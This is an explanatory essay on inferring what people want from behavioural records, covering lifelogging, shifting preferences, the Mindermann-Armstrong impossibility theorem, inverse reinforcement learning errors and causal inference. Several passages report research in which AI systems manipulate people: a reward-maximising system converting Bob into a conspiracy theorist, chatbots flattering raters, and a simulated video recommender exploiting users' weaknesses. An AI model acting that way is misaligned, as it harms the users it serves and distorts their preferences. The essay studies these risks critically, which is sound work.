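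A second life2vec task comes closer to preferences. Savcisens and colleagues had questionnaire answers from 9,794 people and predicted their responses to four statements, including "I prefer jobs that involve active social interaction to those that involve working alone". On that statement, life2vec did significantly better than a simpler neural network. But it predicted a stated preference about work partly from records of the jobs people had held, which depended on who would hire them as well as on what they preferred.

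### Ordinary days and rare choices

Gwern bases his doubts about passive recording on what he calls a "curse of exploration". Daily life is highly predictable, and people spend little of it doing unusual things, considering strange hypothetical choices or examining their preferences. After a while, recording another ordinary day adds almost nothing. He still expects such logs to be useful for starting a model quickly and keeping it up to date.

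His view has some statistical support even if every day is equally informative. The error of an estimate from independent random samples shrinks with the square root of their number, so ten years of data would leave about a third of the error that one year leaves. Nora's days are not independent, because one Tuesday resembles the next, so the improvement would be smaller.

The more serious problem is that the log may contain no choice that bears on the question. Suppose an assistant has to estimate how much salary Nora would give up to live near her friends. Her 3,650 ordinary days don't help, because she never had to choose between the two. Then a firm in another city offers her £8,000 a year more, and she turns it down. If the jobs are otherwise alike, that one decision shows that living near her friends is worth at least £8,000 a year to her.

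A lifelogger can reply that this is exactly why people should record for years, since a long enough record will include the job offer. How long is enough depends on how often such choices arise. If one comes along every ten years on average, at random, the chance that a record of *T* years contains at least one is

1 − e^(−*T*/10)

If a person faces a certain kind of choice about once every ten years, the chance that a record includes at least one is about 0.2% for one week, 39% for five years and 95% for thirty. *Lifelogging for Alignment & Immortality* imagines 1,000 volunteers. Over five years they would face about 500 such choices in total, enough to learn something about how people in general respond, but about 600 of them would face none.

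Rare events can also be the hardest to record. Harris took his camera off wherever recording would have been illegal or unethical, and many people would switch theirs off in a hospital ward or during a divorce. dev errata lists as an open question how much of their lives volunteers could withhold before the data lost its value.

Years of data contain evidence that no single week does, as the lifelogger says. If Nora refuses a real job offer, her refusal is in one way better evidence than her answer to a hypothetical one, because it costs her money. But the amount of evidence grows with the number of revealing choices she makes, and she may make only a handful in a decade. For most questions about her deeper preferences, Gwern's argument holds, and waiting for her to face the relevant choices would be much slower than asking her. The rare events that the lifelogger is waiting for are also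 the most likely to change what she wants.

### Which self should count

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Alice, who has health problems and tells her assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to forget that and order her fast food. A complete record contains both instructions but doesn't show which one the assistant should follow.

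Following the latest instruction would respect what Alice wants now, but it would make it impossible for her to bind herself, which was the point of the first instruction. Following the earliest instruction also leads to absurd results. Carroll and colleagues adapt a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man wants above all to be a poet, even if poetry will not make him happy, and will hate it if he becomes one. An assistant that followed his original ambition would push him into poetry and keep him there against his later wishes.

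In *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019), Richard Pettigrew proposes a compromise in which a person should give weight to the preferences of their past, present and future selves and choose the option that does best overall. A behavioural log doesn't contain those weights, so somebody still has to set them.

L. A. Paul's *Transformative Experience* (2014) describes a further difficulty, which concerns future selves. Some experiences teach people something they could not have learned any other way, as tasting a new fruit does. Some also change what a person cares about most. Paul calls an experience transformative if it does both, and her main example is having a first child. Suppose Nora is deciding whether to become a mother. She can't know what it would be like for her, and she would judge her life afterwards by preferences she doesn't yet have. Paul concludes that Nora can't choose in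 the usual way, by imagining each future and comparing how good it would be.

One reply is that Nora could consult the records of thousands of other parents. If most of those who resembled her were glad they had children, she probably would be too. Paul answers that Nora would then be replacing her own judgment of her future with a statistic, on a matter where people expect to choose for themselves. Paul suggests that Nora could instead ask whether she wants to discover who she would become. Critics reply that people often know enough about an experience without having it. For example, nobody needs to live through a house fire to know that it would be terrible. That seems true of harms that nearly everyone agrees about, but it helps less with parenthood, because people react to it differently and the experience changes how they judge it.

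A record of Nora's first 34 years, however detailed, covers only her life without children. It may show how she coped with earlier upheavals, and that she is patient with her nephews. It contains no evidence of what she would be like as a mother, and that evidence would come only after she had made the choice. Even her later verdict might not settle the matter, because she might be glad of whichever life she got, with a child or without.

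### When the system changes the person

Events in Nora's life have changed her preferences, and an assistant that acts on its model of her can change them too. If it infers that she likes running and fills her evenings with running clubs, she may come to like running more, and next year's log will seem to confirm the inference. In the seven-week trial on X, switching people to the algorithmic feed shifted their political opinions, which is evidence that software can have such effects.

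Researchers usually describe a system's task as a Markov decision process, which consists of the possible states of the world, the actions available, the probability that each action leads to each new state, and a reward function. Carroll and colleagues add the person's "cognitive state", θ, which includes preferences, beliefs and emotions. Each value of θ has its own reward function R_θ, so the same event can score differently depending on who the person has become. The system's actions affect both the world and the person:

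T(*s*′, θ′ | *s*, θ, *a*)

This is the probability that action *a*, taken when the world is in state *s* and the person in state θ, leads to *s*′ and θ′.

In one worked example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing, and doing nothing scores 0. At first Bob doesn't want to see them and scores the first showing at −100. But seeing them turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who scores each further showing at +100. If the system keeps showing them and adds up the scores Bob gives at each step, its total is −100 after one step, 0 after two, +100 after three and +800 after ten. Any system that maximizes this total and plans at least three steps ahead will therefore convert him, even though nobody told it to manipulate people.

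Carroll and colleagues compare eight rules for deciding whose scores should count. Five of them work out as follows for Bob.

| Whose judgment counts | What the system does |
|---|---|
| Bob's at each moment | Converts him, if it plans at least three steps ahead |
| Bob's at the end | Converts him, even when planning one step |
| Bob's at the start | Leaves him alone, but would keep him a conspiracy theorist if he had started as one |
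| Bob's as he would have been without the system | Leaves him alone |
| That of every Bob he could become, none of whom may be worse off than without the system | Leaves him alone |

Recommender systems that learn to maximise clicks over time resemble the rule in the first row. Training chatbots on people's ratings of finished answers resembles the rule in the second row, because flattery or misleading claims in an answer may already have influenced the rater's judgement.

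The last two rules protect Bob from conspiracy theories, but they can also block influence that would help him. Suppose he has just left hospital and hates the idea of physiotherapy, but would value it once he had started. The scores could be the same as before, −100 and then +100, so the rules would stop the system from getting him to exercise. Carroll and colleagues say of their own example that a different story with identical mathematics can make the influence seem desirable. They find that each of the eight rules either risks unwanted influence or is too cautious to be practical, and suggest that there may be no straightforward solution.

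Shortening the system's planning horizon helps only sometimes. A system that looks one step ahead has no incentive to convert Bob, but it may choose clickbait, which gets a click now but loses the user's trust later. A long horizon can favour changing the person. Carroll and colleagues prove this for a simple class of cases where the person can change only once and irreversibly. If the changed person's long-run average score is higher, a system that adds up scores as the person gives them will always influence the person when the horizon is long enough, because the initial loss is fixed while the gain keeps accumulating. An assistant meant to serve someone for decades would have a very long horizon.

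Fresh data doesn't necessarily correct the problem. Gwern thinks a personal model need not solve the general problem of changing values, as long as it drifts slowly enough over one lifetime and keeps checking with its user. Those checks work if the model has drifted, but if the system has changed the user, the user will approve of the change when asked, just as Bob the conspiracy theorist would ask for more conspiracy theories each time the developers retrained the system.

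Kanwal and Tran start from the view that AI systems will influence preferences whatever their designers intend, and propose limits on how. In their scheme, a system tries to improve its estimate of the person's well-being over time, subject to five constraints:

- It should not deepen conflict between the person's momentary wants, goals, identity and values.
- The person, looking back at the end, should not reject how things went.
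- It may shift the person's preferences only so far in total and only so fast, compared with how they would have developed under some baseline.
- It should not increase factual errors in the beliefs that shape those preferences.
- The less certain it is about what the person wants, the more it should keep their options open.

Kanwal and Tran's model tracks a person's beliefs separately from their preferences, so it could distinguish between the two versions of Bob's story. The fourth constraint rules out the conspiracy theories because they would give him false beliefs. The system could still encourage physiotherapy gradually, since that would not. The second constraint would not have protected Bob from the conspiracy theories, because after his conversion he approves of it.

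The scheme is a sketch, and Kanwal and Tran report no experiments. They leave open how to measure the distance between two sets of preferences, how much change to allow, and which baseline to use, though they suggest that a teaching system might be compared with a human tutor. Somebody also has to decide which beliefs are errors. The baseline may be the hardest part to get from a person's records. If Nora has used an assistant for ten years, her log doesn't show how she would have changed without it, so nobody can tell from the log how much of the change in her the assistant caused.

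## Why complete behavioural data still does not determine what someone wants

Suppose a modeller could fill every gap in Nora's records, including how she would have changed without her assistant. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, described a case like this, in which the modeller has unlimited computing power and a table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations. The task is to find any reasonable representation of roughly what that person wants. Christiano called this the "easy goal inference problem" because real modellers have much less to work with, but he considered it far from solved.

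Nora's table would list whether she would turn down £8,000, £9,000 or £90,000 a year to stay near her friends. It would list how she would spend her evenings as a mother, and how she would answer any question about herself. It would also include all the rare choices that a lifelogger might wait decades to record.

An assistant that only had to imitate Nora would need nothing beyond the table. But it would open the video app at 11 p.m., as she does. To help her do better than she does alone, an assistant has to decide which entries in the table are mistakes. Modellers usually choose the model that predicts best, but that test can't identify the mistakes, because the table already predicts everything she does.

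Suppose Nora loses a chess game to her nephew by leaving her queen undefended. She may have missed the threat, or she may have let him win. The modeller can look up what she would do against a stranger with £100 at stake. If she makes the same blunder, she probably missed the threat. But that conclusion assumes she wants the £100, which the modeller would have to infer from other entries in the data in the same way.

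### Planners and reward functions

Mindermann and Armstrong formalised this difficulty as a theorem in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2018). They assume that a person's reward function, R, and planner, *p*, together produce the person's behaviour. The planner is the process that turns R into behaviour, with all its biases and errors. In symbols, *p*(R) = π, where π is the person's policy.

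Even if the modeller knew the person's policy π and environment perfectly, any pair of planner *p* and reward function R that produces π would fit all possible evidence.

Their next premise is that many pairs fit. Every possible reward function belongs to at least one of them, because for any R there is a planner that ignores R and outputs π. The modeller therefore can't rule out any reward function, even one under which Nora loves insomnia and hates her friends. Watching her in more situations wouldn't help, since π already specifies what she does in every situation.

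This matters for anyone who acts on a guess about what someone wants. Suppose an assistant's plans for Nora can score anywhere from −10 to 10 under some reward function R, and it picks a plan that scores 2 (these figures are invented). If R describes what she wants, the plan falls 8 short of the best one. If the opposite function, −R, describes what she wants, the same plan scores −2 and falls 12 short. Whatever plan the assistant picks, at least one of the two shortfalls is 10 or more, which is half the largest possible shortfall. Mindermann and Armstrong draw on a general proof that every policy falls short by at least half the maximum under some reward function.

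### Why simplicity does not help

Several theories often fit the same data, and scientists usually prefer the simplest, a rule known as Occam's razor. "The sun rises every day" and "the sun rises every day until 2 March 2041" fit all past mornings equally well, but the second adds an arbitrary exception. The last premise of the argument is that Occam's razor fails to identify what a person wants.

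Mindermann and Armstrong measure the complexity of something by the length of the shortest computer program that outputs it (its Kolmogorov complexity). They describe three "degenerate" pairs that have very short programs and fit everything a person does. Applied to Nora, they are:

| Account of Nora | Reward function | Planner |
|---|---|---|
| She fully wants everything she does | 1 for whatever she does in each situation, 0 for anything else | Picks the action with the highest score |
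| She wants nothing | 0 for everything | Outputs her actual behaviour, whatever the scores |
| She perfectly pursues the opposite of what she wants | −1 for whatever she does in each situation, 0 for anything else | Picks the action with the lowest score |

Any pair that fits Nora has to reproduce her behaviour, so its program can't be much shorter than the shortest program for π. Each account in the table needs only that program and a few extra lines, such as an instruction to pick the highest score. An account that Nora's friends would recognise also has to specify how heavily she discounts the future, what she tends to forget and which of her late nights were mistakes.

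The formal result needs one more definition. For any planner *p*, let −*p* be the planner that does with R what *p* would do with −R. The two minus signs in the pair (−*p*, −R) cancel, so it produces the same behaviour as (*p*, R). Now choose a constant *c* and a programming language in which converting any fitting pair into one of the degenerate pairs, or into its opposite, adds at most *c* to the length of the program. Then:

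- Each of the three degenerate pairs is within *c* of the shortest pair that fits the person's policy.
- For any pair (*p*, R) that fits, the length of (−*p*, −R) differs from it by at most *c*.

The condition on the language is necessary because someone could design a language in which the correct account of Nora is the single symbol "0". Mindermann and Armstrong argue that ordinary languages meet this condition with a small *c*, since the conversions take only a few lines of code. They also assume that the person always does the same thing in the same state. This is less restrictive than it sounds, because a state can include everything that has happened so far.

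An informal version of the theorem also includes the claim that the degenerate pairs are simpler than any reasonable account, which Mindermann and Armstrong call a conjecture and do not prove. To support it, they point out that biases are full of detail. In one well-known experiment, thinking of the last digits of their social security number changed how much people would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A reasonable account of a person would need to include such differences.

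The argument does not depend much on the conjecture, because even if a reasonable account of Nora were very short, its opposite would be about as short and fit her behaviour equally well. Someone relying on simplicity alone could not tell whether she wanted to be up for breakfast with her friends or to miss it.

### An hour of exercise

The same problem arises between believable accounts, not just the degenerate ones that are easy to dismiss. In an invented example, an hour of exercise takes 6 units of effort now. It would bring Dana health benefits worth 8 units later, but she gives everything that comes later a weight of 0.7. The benefit feels like only 0.7 × 8 = 5.6 to her, less than the effort, so she skips today's session. Eli has no such bias, but the benefit is worth only 5 to him, so he skips it too.

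An assistant could try to distinguish them by asking each to commit to a session next month. The effort is now also in the future, so Dana discounts it to 0.7 × 6 = 4.2. Since 5.6 is more than 4.2, she signs up. Eli still compares 5 with 6 and refuses. The assistant might conclude that Dana really wants to exercise and that skipping it today was a lapse.

Fay makes exactly the same choices as Dana for a different reason. Exercise is worth 5.6 to her and the effort of a session is 6, so she is right to skip it. But a month ahead, she underestimates that effort as only 0.7 of what it will be, or 4.2. Like Dana, she compares 5.6 with 4.2 and signs up, though in her case signing up is the mistake.

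| | Today | Next month | What a session is really worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dana | Skips (5.6 against 6) | Signs up (5.6 against 4.2) | 8 − 6 = 2 |
| Eli | Skips (5 against 6) | Refuses (5 against 6) | 5 − 6 = −1 |
| Fay | Skips (5.6 against 6) | Signs up (5.6 against 4.2) | 5.6 − 6 = −0.4 |

Dana and Fay would have the same entries in the table even if they were offered other kinds of session. Suppose a session costs *k*, and Dana values its benefit at *b* while Fay values it at 0.7*b*. Both go today if 0.7*b* is more than *k*, and both sign up for next month if 0.7*b* is more than 0.7*k*.

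The offer for next month rules out Eli's account. To choose between the other two, the assistant has to assume that either the distant choice or the immediate one reflects what the person wants. If it picks the distant choice, it will hold both women to their commitments, which helps Dana and makes Fay slightly worse off. Many would favour the distant choice because people make it calmly, but others would reply that only the person lacing up her shoes knows what the effort is like.

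### Alice's paper and 99 dull days

In practice, modellers restrict the planners they consider, and this restriction can determine which preferences they infer. In a post about the pitfalls of inverse reinforcement learning, Steinhardt and Evans simulate Alice, who has nine days to write a tedious paper and leaves it until the last day. Each day she can work, which lowers her utility by 1, or wait. Finishing early is slightly better than finishing late. Two models use her choices to estimate how much she values finishing the paper.

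One model assumes that Alice acts in her own interest apart from random errors. Someone who made no errors would write the paper on the first day or never, so the model treats each day of waiting as evidence that Alice doesn't care about it. After six days, the model assigns a very high probability to finishing being worth less to her than the effort it takes. When she writes the paper on the ninth day, the model attributes the whole sequence to a high rate of random error, and its estimate of how much she values finishing returns to roughly where it began.

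The other model also allows for hyperbolic discounting, in which people weigh immediate costs and rewards much more heavily than even slightly delayed ones. It never assigns a high probability to Alice not caring about the paper, because someone who cares but discounts in this way might also wait.

The second model did better because Steinhardt and Evans had thought of the relevant bias and included it. A modeller who had included a preference for working under pressure could have interpreted the nine days in yet another way.

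A wrong theory can also predict behaviour extremely well. In another of their examples, someone does a boring task for 99 days to achieve an important goal on day 100. A model that assumes the person enjoys boring tasks predicts 99 of the 100 days correctly. A model that includes the goal could predict all 100, but if it is slightly wrong about how the person pursues the goal, it might miss two days and score only 98%. A developer who chose the more accurate model would then choose the one that is wrong about what the person wants.

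The two models would make different predictions if a shortcut to the goal appeared, because someone who wanted the goal would take it. Such a choice may never occur in a real log, but a complete table would include it. In another of Steinhardt and Evans's examples, even a complete table would not settle what the person wants. A long-term smoker would carry on smoking even if a treatment that worked for everyone were available, perhaps because he is in denial about the risks or thinks he would relapse anyway. The theory that he values smoking would correctly predict his behaviour in a wide range of imagined situations. Steinhardt and Evans still think that an assistant should not offer him cigarettes at random moments, and that it would not be imposing its own values on him if it held back.

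### What economists can recover from choices

Economists found a related limit that applies even if people make no mistakes. They use dynamic discrete choice models to study decisions such as when to retire. In these models, a person repeatedly picks one of a few options, and each choice affects later ones. Each model includes a payoff for each option and a discount factor, the weight the person gives to the next period relative to the current one. John Rust, whose 1987 work established this approach, showed in 1994 that choices alone do not determine the discount factor.

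In the exercise example, if the effort of exercising today counts as 6, a person's choice depends only on the later benefit multiplied by the weight they give it. A benefit of 8 with a weight of 0.7, a benefit of 7 with a weight of 0.8, and a benefit of 5.6 with a weight of 1 all come to 5.6, so the person skips the session in each case. They may care little about the future or expect little from exercise, and the choice alone doesn't show which.

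Magnac and Thesmar (2002), in *Identifying Dynamic Discrete Decision Processes*, showed that choices determine the payoffs only after an economist fixes the discount factor, the distribution of the random influences on each choice, and the payoff of one reference option. Komarova, Sanches and colleagues (2018) note that, until recently, most results on recovering payoffs relied on the assumption that the other parts of the model were known.

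Abbring and Daljord (2020) observe that researchers usually set the discount factor to some plausible value. Researchers can also look for something that changes future payoffs but not today's. For example, a race in the spring might make a training run more valuable later without making it any easier now. If Nora trains more when she has entered a race, she must give some weight to the future. The assumption that the race doesn't affect today's payoff is called an exclusion restriction. Abbring and Daljord show that such an assumption narrows the discount factor to a finite set of values, which may contain more than one.

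An economist may discover from people's choices that an exclusion restriction is false, but no choice could contradict the assumption that Dana's decisions about the distant future reflect what she wants. Economists often treat patience as one of a person's tastes, which would make a weight of 0.7 part of what Dana wants, while a psychologist may call the same weight a bias. They would predict the same behaviour but disagree about whether to help her get to the gym.

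### Small errors in the assumed planner

Inferring wants from behaviour requires assuming some planner, and the assumption will always be at least slightly wrong. In *The Theoretical Reward Learning Research Agenda*, Joar Skalse asks whether a slightly wrong planner leads to an only slightly wrong reward function. If it does, inverse reinforcement learning may be workable, and developers could use far more data than people will ever provide as ratings. If it doesn't, he thinks they should probably give up on the method.

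*Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2022) could only classify an inferred reward function as equivalent to the true one or not. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) measures how far an inferred reward function is from the true one. The distance is 0 between two reward functions that rank all policies in the same order, and 1 between a reward function and its opposite. Skalse and Abate describe a distance of 0.5 as very large.

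One kind of error turned out to be harmless. A modeller who assumes, as is common, that people choose with some randomness can get the amount wrong and still recover the right ranking of policies. The other results are worse:

- If the observed policy differs even slightly from the one the assumed planner would produce, no distance below 1 is guaranteed.
- If the assumed discount factor is even slightly wrong, no distance below 0.5 is guaranteed.
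- The same holds if the modeller is slightly wrong about how likely each action is to lead to each outcome.

The first result makes sense for choices that are nearly a toss-up. If Nora picks tea 51% of the time, she slightly prefers it to coffee, and if she picks it 49% of the time, she slightly prefers coffee. The two policies are almost identical, but the preferences are opposite.

The result about discounting works differently. Suppose each of Nora's gym visits lasts one time step and the modeller assumes a discount factor of 0.9. The modeller could alter a reward function that fits her behaviour by adding 900 for arriving at the gym and subtracting 1,000 for leaving one step later (invented figures). When she decides at home whether to go, the penalty counts for 0.9 × 1,000 = 900, so it cancels the bonus and the altered function fits her behaviour equally well. If her discount factor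 is really 0.91, the penalty counts for 910 and the altered function makes every visit 10 units worse than the original did, whereas a difference of 2 was enough to decide whether someone should go in the exercise example.

Errors about which outcomes a person wants often come from assuming that the person knows what the modeller knows. *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment* (Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a pedestrian who doesn't realise she is standing in a bike lane. An algorithm that assumes she does might infer that she wants a bicycle to hit her. The paper also gives an upper bound on how much worse an assistant could do because of this kind of error. The bound is proportional to γ/(1 − γ)², where γ is the discount factor. That expression is 90 when γ is 0.9 and 9,900 when γ is 0.99, so mistaken beliefs can matter far more when a person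 plans far ahead.

These results concern guarantees, so they describe the worst case and don't show that a typical small error does much damage. Skalse and Abate's scale also ignores how much is at stake, though a person who gets coffee when she very slightly prefers tea loses almost nothing. Nobody expects Nora to gain 900 by walking into a gym and lose 1,000 by walking out, so a modeller could exclude such reward functions in advance. Skalse and Abate suggest this kind of restriction, but warn that it helps only if the modeller doesn't also exclude the true reward function.

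### What people bring to the problem

Despite the theorem, people constantly infer what others want, and they often agree. Mindermann and Armstrong conclude that people must share assumptions that go beyond simplicity and were not learned from observation alone. The obvious source of these assumptions is a common psychology. Nora's friends get tired, feel embarrassed and put things off themselves, so they never consider the theory that she is perfectly pursuing the opposite of what she wants.

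Rane and colleagues tested how people infer the preferences of someone who may not know all her options. In their example, a walker prefers a bakery in an enclosed courtyard but goes to a fast-food place because she doesn't realise that the buildings she must walk through to reach the bakery are unlocked. The researchers turned this into a maze, where a simulated traveller reached her favourite goal in only one of three attempts because she had not noticed gaps in the walls. A standard algorithm confidently inferred that she preferred the other goal. An algorithm that also considered what she had noticed inferred her preference correctly, and the judgements of 100 human participants were much closer to that algorithm's. The task was easier than everyday life because the researchers asked participants directly whether the traveller knew about the gaps.

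A modeller can therefore use human psychology as a prior, meaning a view of which accounts are likely before seeing any data. This rules out the degenerate accounts and works well for wants that nearly everyone has, such as avoiding injury. It works less well when people interpret the same behaviour differently. Mindermann and Armstrong cite one study in which Americans and Indians explained the same actions in systematically different ways, and another in which people disagreed about which answers to a decision problem were rational. Dana's friends might similarly disagree about whether she should have gone to the gym.

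### Stating the assumptions openly

A modeller can also state the assumptions explicitly. An earlier version of the theorem paper, *Impossibility of deducing preferences and rationality from human policy* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2018), defines a normative assumption as one that lets a system distinguish between two pairs that produce the same policy. Since the pairs also produce the same observations, the assumption cannot come from observation.

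One example is a contestant in a spelling bee who is asked to spell "normative", begins "N, O, A", curses, calls himself an idiot and looks at his feet. His behaviour alone is compatible with any reward function. It becomes evidence that he wanted to spell the word correctly if the system assumes that people show shame when they fail at something they want. A preference for simpler explanations then becomes useful again, because assuming that most displays of shame mean the same sort of thing is simpler than inventing a separate meaning for each.

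Existing methods rely on assumptions about how people plan, even when nobody states them. Armstrong and Mindermann discuss an experiment in which Evans and others inferred which restaurants simulated people liked from the routes they took. The method worked reasonably well, but the researchers considered only six kinds of planner. The simulated people were either consistent, prone to temptation without knowing it, or prone to temptation and aware of it, and each kind either knew which restaurants were open or did not. By considering only these six, the researchers ruled out the possibility that people pursue the opposite of what they want before collecting any data.

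A stated assumption can still be wrong. People also feel ashamed of things they would defend on reflection, such as resting when they are ill, and a system told to prevent shame might keep its user away from anything difficult. But when an assumption is stated openly, the user can object to it. If an assistant tells Fay that it will give her plans more weight than her behaviour on the day, she can reply that her plans are always too ambitious.

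Another normative assumption is that people choose more in line with their values when they have spent time thinking, consulted experts or tried the options. Steinhardt and Evans note that, on this view, it would be enough to predict what a person would choose after reflection. Somebody would still have to decide how much reflection is enough and who provides the information.

### What language models have absorbed

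Writing every assumption by hand would take too long, but language models may make it unnecessary. The novels, advice columns and arguments they train on are full of people explaining one another's behaviour. A model trained on enough of them can usually infer that the contestant in the spelling bee was embarrassed because he wanted to get the word right. In 2018, Armstrong and Mindermann hoped to train an algorithm to recognise irrational behaviour the way people do, and language models now do much of this as a by-product of learning to predict text.

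This doesn't contradict the theorem, because a developer who uses a language model to interpret Nora has made the normative assumption that the way people usually talk about what others want is roughly right. That assumption is sensible in ordinary cases and saves a lot of work. The three degenerate accounts would hardly ever come up.

It helps less where the usual interpretation is wrong for a particular person. Many readers would have agreed with the language model in the email study that someone who orders food deliveries values convenience, and they could all have been wrong. Written advice also tends to favour exercise, early nights and saving money. A model trained on a lot of it might treat every skipped session as a lapse, which would suit Dana but be unfair to Fay. Where people disagree about what counts as a mistake, the text contains the same disagreement, so the developer or the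 user still has to settle it.

### Modest tasks

For many tasks, approximate knowledge is enough. Christiano accepted that inferring goals works in narrow domains where people behave almost rationally and a simple model of their errors is nearly right. Driving is one such domain, but designing a city or running a company is not, because those decisions affect many parts of life and no simple model covers the mistakes people make about them.

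How much an assistant has to know also depends on how forcefully it acts. If it sends Dana and Fay a reminder, that may get Dana to the gym, and Fay can dismiss it in a second or two. Before it charges them £50 for every missed session, it needs to be able to tell them apart.

Armstrong and Mindermann point out that a system which simply maximises a person's reward function can score higher by taking decisions away from her if she plans imperfectly, because she will always miss out on some reward. Their formal model has no notion of self-determination that would count against this. A developer who wants the assistant to go no further than reminders has to add that limit separately. The limit also reduces the harm the assistant can do when its account of the person is wrong.

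### Exploiting a known bias

To infer what Dana wants from what she does, a system also has to learn how she makes decisions, including the biases that lead her to act against her own preferences. In *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities*, Gorman and Armstrong (2022) warn that this knowledge also makes it possible to exploit her.

They simulated a recommendation system that picks one video a day from 1,000 and tries to get the user to watch it to the end. Each video has five features that match or fail to match the user's preferences, such as genre and storyline, and five that work on the user's weaknesses, such as cliffhangers. The chance that the user finishes a video is

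e^(−Δ_R² − Δ_p²)

where Δ_R is the distance between the video and the user's preferences, and Δ_p is the distance between the video's tricks and the ones the user is susceptible to. A close match on either makes the user more likely to keep watching, but the user benefits only from a match with their preferences. Gorman and Armstrong score the benefit as 10 − 100Δ_R², where 0 means that the user would have been equally well off doing something else.

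On average across 150 simulated users, a system given both their preferences and their weaknesses got them to finish about 77% of its videos and left them worse off by about 2.4 a day. When a system always picked the video they would most prefer, users finished only about 46% of its videos but gained about 3. A system initially given only the preferences did less harm at first, but more as it learned users' weaknesses from what they watched.

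Some of this follows from how Gorman and Armstrong built the simulation. They assumed that tricks would raise viewing without benefiting anyone, so the size of the harm is weak evidence about real video sites. The system that helped its users also had full knowledge of their preferences, so the difference came largely from the systems' objectives. Gorman and Armstrong conclude that it is safer for a system to learn people's values directly than to learn their biases first and infer the values from behaviour.

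Dana's assistant has learned that she gives anything in the future 0.7 times the weight she gives the present, and it uses this to get her to the gym. A company that knew the same figure could offer her something that brings 5 units of pleasure now and takes away 7 later. The later loss would feel like 4.9 to her, so she would accept the offer and end up 2 units worse off.

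## Why a pattern in the data is not an explanation

Dana's assistant could get her to the gym because it had learned why she stayed at home. A behavioural log doesn't usually record why someone did something, so a system that starts from one has to infer the reason. Counting can show that two things occur together, but it takes more evidence to show that one causes the other, and more still to show that the person acted for a particular reason.

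### Two hundred nights

In an invented example, Nora's assistant has a log of 200 nights that records whether she read medical pages online and whether she ordered takeaway each night. Her father is ill on 100 of these nights, but the log doesn't record this because he lives nearby and she visits him in person.

| | Nights | Nights with takeaway | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Father ill, Nora reads | 80 | 60 | 75% |
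| Father ill, Nora doesn't read | 20 | 15 | 75% |
| Father well, Nora reads | 20 | 5 | 25% |
| Father well, Nora doesn't read | 80 | 20 | 25% |

Reading medical pages makes no difference to how often Nora orders takeaway, whether her father is ill or well. But the assistant has only the combined totals, in which she ordered on 65% of the nights when she read medical pages and on 35% of the nights when she didn't. The correlation is 0.30, about as strong as the weakest of the links between Facebook Likes and personality. Two unrelated habits would almost never produce such a wide gap by chance, unless the nights depend heavily on one another. The two do go together, so the assistant can reasonably expect an order when Nora opens a medical page.

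Suppose Nora wants to spend less on takeaway, and the assistant blocks the medical pages. Her overall rate of ordering stays at 50%, because she still orders on 75 of the nights when her father is ill and on 25 of the others. If reading the pages caused the orders, the rate would have fallen to 35%. Her father's illness is a confounder, a factor that influences two recorded things and so makes them occur together even though neither causes the other.

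The computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced a notation for this difference. P(takeaway | reads) is the chance of takeaway on nights when Nora happens to read, and P(takeaway | do(reads)) is the chance if somebody makes her read:

P(takeaway | reads) = 0.75 × 0.8 + 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.65

P(takeaway | do(reads)) = 0.75 × 0.5 + 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.50

The top line uses 0.8 because her father is ill on 80% of the nights when she chooses to read. The bottom line uses 0.5 because making her read doesn't make him ill, so he is still ill on half the nights.

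Anyone who knew when Nora's father was ill could find the mistake in a minute by splitting the nights as the table does. Nora cares about her father here, but the log contains no record of him, so someone who had only the log would have no reason to try that split.

### Causes and reasons

The philosopher James Woodward argued in *Making Things Happen* (2003) that an explanation answers questions about what would have happened if things had been different. A falling barometer is a good sign of a storm, but holding the needle still would not prevent the storm. Low air pressure helps explain the storm because the weather would have been different if the pressure had been high.

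On this account, an explanation is better if it answers more of these questions. If the assistant knows that Nora orders takeaway because her father is ill, it knows what to expect if he recovers. If it also knows that she sits with him until nine, by which time the shops have shut, it knows what to expect if the shops stay open later or her brother takes over the visits.

The most direct evidence for a cause comes from an intervention, which means deliberately changing one thing to see what else changes. The assistant could toss a coin each evening to decide whether to block the pages, then compare the two sets of nights. Without an experiment, it would have to know which other factors matter and compare nights that were alike in all of them.

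Some causes of an action are not reasons for it. A bad night's sleep may cause Nora to snap at a colleague, but it isn't her reason for snapping. In *Actions, Reasons, and Causes* (1963), Donald Davidson described a reason as a desire paired with a belief that the action will help satisfy it. For example, Nora orders in because she wants to spend the evening with her father and believes that ordering in will free the hour she would have spent cooking.

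Many philosophers at the time held that a reason makes an action intelligible without causing it. Davidson replied that people can have a reason to do something, and do it, without doing it for that reason. Nora might also want to support a friend's noodle bar, which would make equally good sense of her order, even though she would have ordered from anyone that night. According to Davidson, the reason she acted on differs from the one she merely had in that it caused her to order.

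Donald Davidson later added that causing an action is not quite enough to make a wish the reason for it. A climber might want to be rid of the weight of the man on his rope, and the thought might unnerve him so much that he loosens his grip by accident. His wish caused the fall, but he didn't let go for that reason.

If reasons are causes, Woodward's questions apply to them too, and those questions are about what the person believed. Suppose the hospital mistakenly tells Nora that her father has gone home and is asleep. If she then cooks, it was her belief that he was waiting for her that kept her from cooking on other nights, since his condition hasn't changed.

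Two people's behaviour can have the same cause even though their reasons differ. Suppose Omar also orders takeaway when his father is ill, at the same rates as Nora, but he does it because he doesn't want to do anything else after an evening of his father's complaints. If a neighbour offered to take over the visits, Omar would accept gladly, but Nora might be hurt. An assistant that correctly identified illness as the cause in both cases could still make that offer to the wrong person.

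### Seeing, doing and imagining

Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2020), in *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*, divide questions about causes into three layers, which correspond roughly to seeing, doing and imagining. For Nora, they might be:

- **Seeing:** How often does she order takeaway on nights when she reads medical pages?
- **Doing:** How often would she order if somebody blocked the pages?
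- **Imagining:** Last Tuesday she read and then ordered. Would she have ordered that night if she hadn't read?

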